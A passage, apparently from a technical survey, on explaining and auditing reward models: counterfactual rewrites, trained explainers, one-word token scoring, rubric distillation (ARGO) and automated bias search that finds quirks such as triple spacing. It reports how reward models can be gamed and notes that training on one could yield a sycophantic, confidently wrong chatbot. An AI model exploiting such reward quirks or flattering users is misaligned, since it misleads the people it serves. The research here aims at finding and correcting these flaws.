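Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, had already tried this kind of explanation on a task that did not involve language. In a simulated burning building, an agent earns rewards for rescuing people and reducing the fire. Each explanation showed part of the agent's path beside an alternative path from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. A search algorithm chose the alternatives by six criteria, such as a large difference in reward and similarity to the original path. The researchers trained a neural network on 800 of these explanations instead of testing them on people, and its predictions for new paths had a correlation of at most 0.60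 with the real rewards.

Jiang and colleagues brought the idea to text, in the method behind the earlier example about exam advice. They start with a prompt, a winning answer $y_+$, a losing answer $y_-$ and a fixed list of 15 attributes: avoidance of the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in an answer. It then rewrites the text around those words, making the winner worse or the loser better. This produces 30 new answers, which the reward model scores. A rewrite flips the preference if

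$$r(x,y_+')<r(x,y_-)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x,y_-')>r(x,y_+)$$

where the prime marks the rewritten answer. A rewrite that flips the preference is a counterfactual, and Jiang and colleagues treat its attribute as strongly relevant to the verdict. A rewrite that leaves the preference in place is a semifactual, and its attribute counts as weakly relevant.

In one case, two reward models both preferred an answer that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. The first model changed its preference when GPT-4o made the winning answer worse in appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness or informativeness. The second changed its preference only when the answer was made worse in sensitivity or informativeness. The researchers conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy reason for its choice. A developer could not have learned this from the original scores.

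They tested the method on three reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, using 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The method found at least one flip by worsening the winner and at least one by improving the loser for 69% of comparisons in a harmlessness dataset and 80% in a helpfulness dataset. Random rewrites by GPT-4o did this for 22% and 21%. On a third dataset, where answers run to about 800 words, the method's rate was 33%, so for long answers it usually fails on one or both sides.

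Whether an edit flips a preference also depends on how close the original scores were. If the answers scored 2.0 and 0.6, an edit that lowers the winner's score by one point leaves it ahead. The same edit reverses the preference if the scores were 2.0 and 1.5. A count of flips therefore reflects both how much an attribute affects the score and how close the original scores were.

Another problem is that the method instructs GPT-4o to make the answer worse (or better) than the other answer overall, as well as on the named attribute. A flip recorded under "clarity" may therefore come from a general decline in quality, and the method has no second rewrite to cancel out that decline.

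The most convincing result came from a much smaller edit. When GPT-4o rewrote evasive replies such as "What do you mean?" to be less appropriate, it often just inserted "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs. The 1.4-billion-parameter model preferred the rude version in 75% of them, and two highly ranked 8-billion-parameter models did so in 30% and 15%. Because the edit adds only two words, little else could explain the higher score.

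### Training a model to write the explanations

A fixed list cannot include a preference nobody thought of, and a word like "clarity" is too vague to guide edits. For their system RewardExplainer, He and colleagues instead train a language model to write free-form explanations, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of answers that the target reward model has scored and writes possible reasons for each preference. A smaller model, the explainer, learns to imitate these reasons. The explainer then proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and every reason goes through the two faithfulness tests from the first section. ADD puts the behaviour into the losing answer, and REMOVE takes it out of the winning one. Reasons that pass both tests become preferred examples, and an equal number of the others become rejected ones. Direct Preference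 Optimization then trains the explainer directly on these examples, making it more likely to write reasons like the preferred ones. After this training, the explainer can explain a new pair without running any tests.

The next table gives the results for FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as the explainer. Each method produced three explanations for each of 300 new pairs.

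| Source of the explanations | Pass ADD | Pass REMOVE | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations (fixed list) | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer, after preference training | 65% | 59% | 48% |

When trained only to imitate its teacher, the explainer did slightly worse than the teacher. Training on the test results raised the share that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. For two other reward models, the same explainer reached 41% and 43%, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o.

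The 21% for contrastive explanations measures how often a guess from the fixed list of attributes turns out to be correct, because in this comparison GPT-4o picked three attributes before any test took place. The original method of Jiang and colleagues tries all 15 attributes and reports which ones flipped the preference, so the figure does not measure how often that method is wrong.

Even with the best explainer, more than half of the explanations fail at least one test: 17% pass only ADD, 10% pass only REMOVE and 25% pass neither. A developer who hasn't run the tests on an explanation should treat it as a hypothesis.

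A true explanation can still fail a test. Answer A in the invented table gained 0.4 points from its friendly tone, but that explanation would fail REMOVE because the rewrite also corrects typos, which raises the score from 1.6 to 2.0. He and colleagues compare each edited answer with the original rather than with a second rewrite, though they do tell the rewriting model to leave existing errors alone. Other explanations may have failed because they could not be tested. If score changes were random, about half would pass each test, but explanations from the fixed list passed each one only 27% or 28% of the time. This could be because many were counted as failures when both answers already showed the behaviour or no small edit could add it.

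Requiring both tests gives some protection against false passes, because a side effect that always raises the score cannot help a useless explanation pass REMOVE. But a false explanation can still pass both tests if a side effect appears and disappears with the behaviour.

The test is also easy to pass, because only the direction of the change in score counts. For a prompt asking why waves are always on land, the winning answer scored 8.8 points higher than the losing one. The proposed reason was that it invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered the score by just 0.3 points, which was enough to pass. Adding one to the losing answer raised its score by 2.5 points, but the edit also replaced an irrelevant question about water on the moon, and the score may have risen because that question was gone.

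These explanations can uncover something a developer would want to fix. One prompt asked for the solution of $2v-24+26=0$, which is $-1$. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to an answer that worked step by step to 24, and 2.4 to one that only stated 4. RewardExplainer identified the step-by-step working as a reason for the preference. Removing it lowered the preferred answer's score by 3.6 points, more than its 2.4-point lead, so the reward model scored one wrong answer above another largely because it showed its working. RewardExplainer also identified two other behaviours as reasons, and removing those lowered the score by 0.5 and 1.0 points. The three drops add up to 5.1 points, about twice the lead, so the effects must overlap and cannot be read as shares of the difference between the two scores.

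The explainer trains on the same kind of test that later grades it, so it may partly have learned to name behaviours that are easy to add and remove. In a separate check, a language model that saw one explanation and both answers picked the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time, up from 74% after imitation alone. The explanations therefore describe the winning answer well, but what they describe may have nothing to do with why it won.

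### Using the explanations to correct the reward model

Other researchers look for biases with evolutionary search or edit the reward head directly, while He and colleagues use their explanations to make new training data. They ran RewardExplainer on 50 pairs for each reward model and kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair. For RM-Mistral-7B, the reasons they kept suggested six biases: padding, prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's context, covering more than the question asked, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

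GPT-4o then wrote each bias into answers that people had rejected, and a second check kept the pairs in which the preferred answer was still better in substance. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model. The researchers trained each reward model further on these pairs and an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total amount of ordinary data. The first benchmark in the table tests resistance to reward hacking, in which answers earn high scores without being good, and the second tests for biased judgments. Higher scores are better on both.

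| Benchmark | Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench | Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Skywork (1.7B) | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

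FsfairX gained 7.6 points on RewardHackBench, but the control showed that ordinary data alone produced 4.6 of them. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data accounts for only 2.5 of the 7.8 points gained. Skywork, which started strongest, barely changed. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, FsfairX rose by 1.7 points, while RM-Mistral-7B fell by 1.3 and Skywork by 0.4. Because the control used ordinary data rather than a ready-made list of biases, the experiment does not show how much the discovery step contributed.

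Training of this kind can also overcorrect. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method on their five preselected features and reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. The risk is lower in the method used by He and colleagues, which starts from pairs where the model and the human label disagree. Still, one of their six biases is giving precise ranges of uncertainty, which readers may well want when the ranges are right.

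### Whether local explanations add up

Jiang and colleagues build their global summary by counting how often each attribute's rewrite flips the preference. Encouragingly, the reward model that stood out on the harmlessness dataset for its sensitivity to harmlessness and related attributes was also the only one of the three trained on that dataset.

But the ranking of the attributes depended on whether GPT-4o rewrote the winning or the losing answer. For each reward model, the researchers ranked the 15 attributes once by the flips from worsening winners and once by the flips from improving losers. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values ran from 0.03 to 0.49. At 0.03, the two rankings agree on which attribute matters more in about 52% of the 105 possible pairs, hardly better than chance. Part of the reason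 may be that clarity is easy to ruin in a good answer and hard to add to a poor one. If so, no single figure can summarize how sensitive a reward model is to clarity.

RATE avoids some of this by fixing one attribute and one set of answers in advance. Its average is a valid global result, but only for that attribute and that mix of prompts. The average can still hide opposite effects, for example if bullet points raise the scores of recipes but lower those of condolence letters.

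Open-ended explanations are harder to combine. He and colleagues generated explanations for 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, grouped the similar ones, and had language models merge the groups into 15 general preferences. One of these is that the reward model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, and another is that it favours answers that add background and wider implications. Both may be true of different prompts, but the list doesn't show how strong each preference is or when it applies. A reader could therefore use it to predict either that a one-line reply about boiling an egg will beat a page on the chemistry of eggs, or the reverse. Each original explanation was tied to a particular prompt, but the merging removed that link. It also filtered out patterns specific to one task or subject, which readers may need to tell when each preference applies.

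## Summarising what a reward model prefers overall

When He and colleagues merged their local explanations into 15 general preferences, the list implied that one reward model favours both plain answers and expansive ones. Two other methods summarise the whole model directly. One uses the reward model to score every possible one-word answer to a question, then examines the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The other searches for a written list of grading criteria (a rubric) that leads a separate language model to make the same choices as the reward model. Both complement methods that extract nameable features from preference data or use evolutionary search to look for biases.

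### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Scoring every token avoids the main weakness of the fixed lists in the previous section, which was that someone had to think of each attribute in advance.

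Two of the models came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same preference data. Their lists still look quite different.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | LOVE (4.6), felicity (4.5), sonder (4.2), Wonder (4.2), HOPE (4.2) | freedom (3.4), LOVE (3.3), LIFE (3.2), CONNECTION (3.0), imagination (2.8) |
| Lowest scores | words for murder and rape, "Hitler", slurs (about −9.5) | fragments of program code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" (about −11) |

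("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

The researchers think the bottom of the Gemma list reflects training for harmlessness, and the code fragments in the Llama list reflect training for helpfulness. Words for minority groups also appear near the bottom of both lists. The researchers suggest this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so the reward model gives them low scores even without hostile text around them.

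To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things and asks which they rank higher. On average, a reward model and the site's users ranked about 65% of pairs the same way, while two reward models did so for about 78%. Users ranked "Universe" first out of about 7,500 items, but the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" came about 200th among users and about 6,600th among the models. The site's visitors don't represent the public, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question from the models, so small differences mean little, but the gap of more than 6,000 places for "Black people" is harder to dismiss.

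Two findings complicate reading these lists as a ranking of values. First, common words tended to score higher than rare ones, in some models even after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was. Second, when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the order did not simply reverse. Code fragments scored badly on both questions, while "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. A word's score therefore depends partly on how acceptable it is as a reply, regardless of the reward model's preference for the thing it names.

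### Values inherited from the starting model

The two reward models in the table began as different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains the models' difference over "love" and "freedom".

They replaced the single question with 54 versions, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst. They also used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, instead of relying on their own reading of the lists. One word list covers "agency", or the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as freedom, success and ability. The other covers "communion", or relationships with others, with words such as love, family and friendship.

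Among the same ten reward models, the six built on Llama ranked agency words higher than the four built on Gemma did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If both groups' rankings followed bell curves of equal width, a random value from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

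Both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. The summary "Llama prefers freedom and Gemma prefers love" is therefore too strong.

The evidence from a second word list, which covered five moral themes, is weaker. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both the positive and the negative questions, and Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. If a reward model favours "authority" as both the best and the worst thing in the world, it may simply favour the word regardless of the question.

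Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They took the log ratio that *Direct Preference Optimization* uses to recover a reward from a trained model and its starting model, and applied it to Llama and Gemma. Nobody trained Llama from Gemma, but the ratio still describes how they differ. Its drawback is that it exaggerates differences between words neither model would use. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8. A word that rises from 20% to 50% gets only 0.9. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the word's average probability under the two models:

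$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

With $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama, the rare word now scores 0.000007 and the common one 0.32. On the original "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens, and only a formatting mark ranked below "Love". The researchers tried 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them. The agency and communion lists showed the same split in versions of the two models that had only been pretrained, so the difference predates any preference data.

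### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models lose these leanings as they learn from human choices. They trained pairs of reward models, one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. On a second collection, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. The gap was smaller with more data, and the two models became close at roughly 100,000 pairs.

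Two further cases suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 pairs. Two existing reward models, one from each of the original families, still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

That last result may partly reflect how those models were trained. Their developers used an unusual method that deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, so it may preserve the language model's leanings too. The two models in the table above belong to the same family, so the method may also partly explain the most vivid example, the contrast between "love" and "freedom".

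The finding means that an unwanted preference could come from the starting model, as well as from the labellers or the patterns in their data. A developer who changes the labelling instructions won't necessarily remove a preference that was in the network before labelling began. Choosing a different starting model might remove it, but could introduce other preferences.

### What one word can say about a long answer

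Users rarely want one-word replies, and a policy in training rarely writes them. But exhaustive search can't cover much longer replies, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers and about $10^{51}$ ten-token ones.

To find high-scoring answers longer than one token, the 2025 researchers used a search that follows the reward model's gradient and swaps tokens to raise the score. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. On the "greatest thing" question, it found sequences of two or three tokens that combined "LOVE" or "LIFE" with the asterisks that mark bold type. The Gemma-based model in the table scored these above 9, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE" alone. "LOVE" scores only 0.7 points more than "miracle", which is 22nd on that model's list. Adding a little formatting therefore changed the score several times as much as choosing among the top 22 tokens,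 an effect that a list of single tokens can't show. With longer sequences, the search mostly found ungrammatical strings, including one that ended "Cheers friend !"

Christian and colleagues take their two- and three-token searches as preliminary evidence that the one-word results generalise. Some patterns do recur, such as low scores for code fragments. But these searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama holds in longer text. The researchers also didn't train a policy on any of these reward models to see whether it wrote more about love or freedom.

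A direct test would use matched Llama- and Gemma-based reward models to score two full answers to an ordinary question, such as whether to take a job far from home. The answers would be equal in quality, but one would stress independence and the other family. The double rewrites that Reber and colleagues used could produce these answers. Until someone runs such a test, the one-word results are useful for forming hypotheses about a reward model, but they are a weak basis for predicting which of two 300-word answers it will score higher.

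### Distilling the model into a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI start from full-length answers instead. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), looks for a rubric that makes an LLM judge behave like the reward model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. The judge in ARGO never changes, and only the rubric in its prompt does. The aim is to minimise

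$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and $P_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's. The pair from the first section has scores of 2.0 and 0.6, which give a reward model probability of 0.80. If the judge also gives 0.80, the penalty is zero. If it gives 0.60, the penalty is 0.09, and if it gives 0.20, the penalty is 0.83. When both probabilities are near 0.5, the penalty is small even if the reward model and the judge pick different winners. For example, it is only 0.003 when the reward model gives 0.52 and the judge gives 0.48.

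A rubric is text, so nobody can adjust it smoothly the way training adjusts a network's weights. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write rubrics, in a loop of four steps:

1. The rubric writer proposes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs, and ARGO computes how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched best.
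4. ARGO revises the writer's prompt with feedback on what worked and what didn't.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users (population A), and the other learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (population B).

A top-scoring rubric for population A's reward model ranks relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code or lists second ("Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"), and accuracy fourth. According to the rubric, the model also seems to favour a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise, and may penalise a refusal to guess. The rubric for population B's model ranks giving exactly what the user asked for, and little more, first and accuracy second. It penalises menus of options, invented details and false claims of having done something, such as "email sent".

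From this, a developer can see that reinforcement learning on population A's scores might produce a chatbot that flatters its users and makes confident mistakes. Sodhi and colleagues compare this risk to the sycophancy OpenAI had seen in GPT-4o. But the rubrics may differ for reasons other than taste, because the two populations judged different prompts and answers. For example, experts who mostly saw requests with strict formats would produce a rubric about strict formats.

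When applied to a reward model for web pages, the method produced a rubric that put content, layout and typography ahead of whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model favoured a better-looking page with broken buttons.

### Simpler rubrics, higher accuracy

The rubrics for population B changed during training. In the first 200 steps they contained many overrides, such as capping the overall score at 3 for a made-up citation, however good the rest of the answer was. Between steps 200 and 600 they gave percentages instead, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600 most of the caps and percentages disappeared, leaving a list of described criteria. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply at two points in the run, roughly at the boundaries between the three styles.

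Sodhi and colleagues think the early rules were brittle and easy to misapply, so dropping them helped the rubric generalise. That is plausible, and a shorter rubric is also easier for a person to read. But the late rubrics leave the judge to decide how much each criterion counts. The final rubric predicts better, but it lacks the middle-period percentages from which a reader could learn whether population B's reward model would sacrifice some accuracy for brevity.

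### The choices the rubric misses

For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics trained on the users' original choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in individual judgments, giving the search a cleaner signal. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Elsewhere in their work, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, the rubrics trained on users' choices were tested against labels from a different source than their training labels.

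With 76% accuracy, the judge disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four. Some of these will be close calls, which the training objective barely penalises but which count as full errors in the accuracy figure. Others probably come from using one rubric for everything. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that a single rubric can be too coarse for tasks as different as sales reports and legal documents, and propose adding a prompt-specific part. The rest may involve preferences that nobody would think to write down, or that change with small differences in wording. We can't tell from the accuracy figure how many disagreements fall into each group, which matters because a strong preference missing from the rubric could shape a policy in training more than several of the criteria in it.

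The rubric doesn't account for all of the judge's 76% accuracy either. The judge is a capable language model that has itself learned from human preferences, so it would agree with the reward model fairly often without a rubric. By the measure from the first section, a rise from 60% to 76% would be 40% of the possible improvement, while a rise from 70% to 76% would be only 20%. Sodhi and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy without the rubric, so the size of the rubric's contribution is unknown.

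### How much the judge fills in

Earlier work on human preference data suggests that the judge's contribution can be large. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles that might explain people's choices, kept those that helped a judge reproduce the choices, and tested them on new pairs. On an ordinary dataset, GPT-4o predicted people's choices about as well without the principles as with them.

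The researchers then reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. Without any principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels, which implies about 73% agreement with the originals. With principles derived from the reversed labels, it reached 66%. These principles went against GPT-4o's default judgments, so the 39-point gain must come from the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles, so a rubric's accuracy depends on both the rubric and the model applying it.

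In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics from six methods on four sets of human preferences, using three judges. After they tuned their own rubrics, all six methods averaged between 67.5% and 68.7%. The rubrics differ greatly in content, so such similar scores would be surprising if they depended mainly on the rubrics. One method reached 68.2% with four general criteria derived from a description of the task, without using any preference data.

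*Auto-Rubric* (2025), which can distil a rubric from as few as 70 preference pairs, had the highest average. Roy and colleagues checked its twenty criteria on one of the datasets and found that fewer than one applied to each prompt on average, so the judge must have decided many of those comparisons largely without the rubric. With the smallest of the three judges, the tuned *PReMISE* rubric did worse than no rubric.

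Even a rubric that applies to every prompt can leave open which answer is better. Suppose someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays under twelve words. A rubric that lists all four features as merits, without weights, doesn't determine a winner. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 200 conflicts of this kind in both orders. It picked a winner in 44% of the 400 cases, and in 29.8% of the 400 it did so without stating what trade-off it had made. When the instructions explicitly told it to withhold a verdict on conflicts, it always did. ARGO asks its judge for a preference on every pair, so the judge has to supply its own weights whenever the criteria conflict and the rubric has none.

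The wording of a rubric could add to this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rubric's text alone contains signal that correlates with judges' verdicts. This should be less of a problem for ARGO, where both answers in a pair are judged against the same rubric.

Two checks would help to separate the rubric's effect from the judge's own preferences. Developers could reverse the reward model's preferences, as Findeis and colleagues did with human labels, and see how well ARGO recovers the reversed preferences. Or they could use population A's rubric to predict population B's reward model. If it did nearly as well as B's own rubric, most of the agreement would come from preferences that the judge and both reward models share, and the differences between the two rubrics would explain little of it.

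### Comparing the two summaries

A rubric is the easier of the two to understand and act on. "Accepts the user's premise" points to a problem a developer can recognise, while a score of 4.2 for "sonder" doesn't suggest any obvious action. But the rubric may be less clear than it looks, because two readers can apply the same criterion differently. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which four people rated each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. The researchers predicted a winner whenever one answer was at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. Predictions based on a person's own ratings contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but predictions based on the average ratings of the other three people contradicted it in 28.8%. ARGO's 76% similarly depends on how the judge understands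 "concrete" or "natural", and a person reading the rubric may understand those words differently.

The word lists are more faithful, at least within their narrow range. Every entry is a score the reward model gave, and the only doubtful step is inferring a value from the word. ARGO selects rubrics for agreement on existing answers, so a rubric that rewards confidence might succeed only because confident answers tend to be more complete, like the earlier explanation that attributed a preference to bullet points instead of length. The add-and-remove tests that He and colleagues used for local explanations would work here too. Sodhi and colleagues report accuracy for whole rubrics but not for single criteria. They also say it is unclear whether people can get a better policy by editing a rubric to remove a preference.

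The rubric, unlike the word lists, has been tested on the right kind of answer for predicting new cases. To reach its 76%, it needs a page of text and a run of the judge for every comparison. No published test has measured how well a person could predict the reward model's choices after reading either summary.

The two methods miss different preferences, which is a reason to use both. A criterion that decides one comparison in 500 can raise a rubric's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so ARGO is unlikely to find it. The low score for "homosexuals" could easily reflect such a preference, since few prompts in a general dataset would make it relevant. It appeared in the token lists because the researchers scored every word, including those that hardly ever decide a comparison.

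## Searching automatically for preferences nobody intended

A rubric like ARGO's is unlikely to include a preference that rarely decides a comparison, and some preferences never affect comparisons in ordinary data. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, gives many answers a higher score if they have three spaces between words instead of one. Almost no ordinary answers have this spacing, so a summary of the model's choices between ordinary answers would not include this preference.

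Developers can test for a bias they already suspect, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) does for length, sycophancy and overconfidence. But hardly anyone would suspect a preference for triple spacing, and no list could cover every odd preference a reward model might have. Finding these preferences requires generating guesses, including strange ones, testing them and following up the promising ones. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models for most of this search.

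### Two measures of a bias

Because human judgments are expensive, an LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people. Another language model rewrites answers into pairs with and without an attribute $A$. Two averages over these pairs then measure the bias:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_{A=1})-R(x,y_{A=0})\big],\qquad J(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y_{A=1},y_{A=0})\big]$$

$R(A)$ is the average number of points the attribute adds to the score. $J(A)$ is the judge's win rate for the version with the attribute, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With one win, one tie and two losses, $J(A)$ is 0.375. An attribute is a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$.

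Both numbers depend on the prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, rewriting an answer as a list changed Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it added 2.30 points. Wang and colleagues therefore search one topic at a time. They wrote 20 topics, ranging from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams, and had language models write the prompts for each.

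### How the search works

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then looks at several answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that might explain the scores. The researchers reverse the scores first, so that the reward model's favourites appear to be the worst answers, which encourages the proposer to look for flaws. They also don't mention reward model biases, in case it simply lists the well-known ones.
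2. **Test.** GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, adds each attribute to a batch of answers, and the researchers calculate $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
3. **Select.** The search drops the weakest candidates on each measure. It then keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and these compete with the survivors in the next round. After five rounds of testing, at most ten candidates remain for each topic.
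5. **Validate.** The remaining candidates face new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies.

When a search tests many candidates, some will pass by chance. Among 100 useless candidates, about five would pass a test at the usual 5% level. The validation step allows for this with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. The researchers then remove duplicates and keep only the candidates they consider undesirable.

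### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

At the time, Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, and the researchers tested these again on unseen prompts. To pass, a candidate needed evidence from at least two of the three rewriting models, so the researchers doubled the middle p-value, multiplied it by 17 and required a result below 0.01. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of them, with the range across the three rewriting models.

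| Topic | Added attribute | Points added | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The AI's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| The AI's consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
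| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21% to 57% |

The final test mattered because the search had used only GPT-5-mini for rewriting, and so favoured attributes that benefited from that model's side effects. For TikTok ideas, long paragraphs added 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini wrote them, but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two models, and this candidate failed. Using several rewriting models doesn't remove side effects they all share. To save money, the researchers mostly compared a rewrite with the original answer, so these side effects don't cancel as they do in the double rewrites of Reber and colleagues.

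### From a typo to triple spaces

The triple-spacing bias began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The proposer detected it, and later rounds changed the idea step by step.

| Generation | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
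| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave lower scores to responses with the first two attributes, so a search that kept only confirmed biases would have abandoned this line of attributes immediately. The search probably kept them because the judge rated them so poorly, which put them near the Pareto frontier. The values come from different small batches of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. On the unseen prompts, triple spacing added more than a point.

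The effect of triple spacing varies by topic. Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics and found that it raised scores for answers about conspiracy theories by 2.37 points but lowered scores for workplace emails by 3.68. The average effect was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven. Saying that Skywork-V2-8B prefers triple spaces is therefore a poor guide to new cases unless the relevant topics are listed.

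A policy trained on these scores might never learn the habit, as the researchers acknowledge. Triple spaces and invented quotations each add about 1.2 points on their own topics. Under the first section's formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta=0.1$, that multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Uncited quotations already appeared in 1.6% of the sampled answers, so an ideal policy starting from that rate would include one nearly every time. But if the starting model uses triple spacing in one answer in a billion, the ideal policy would still use it in only about one in 6,000. Real training would probably never produce a triple-spaced answer to reward.

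### Whether evolution helps, and what the search misses

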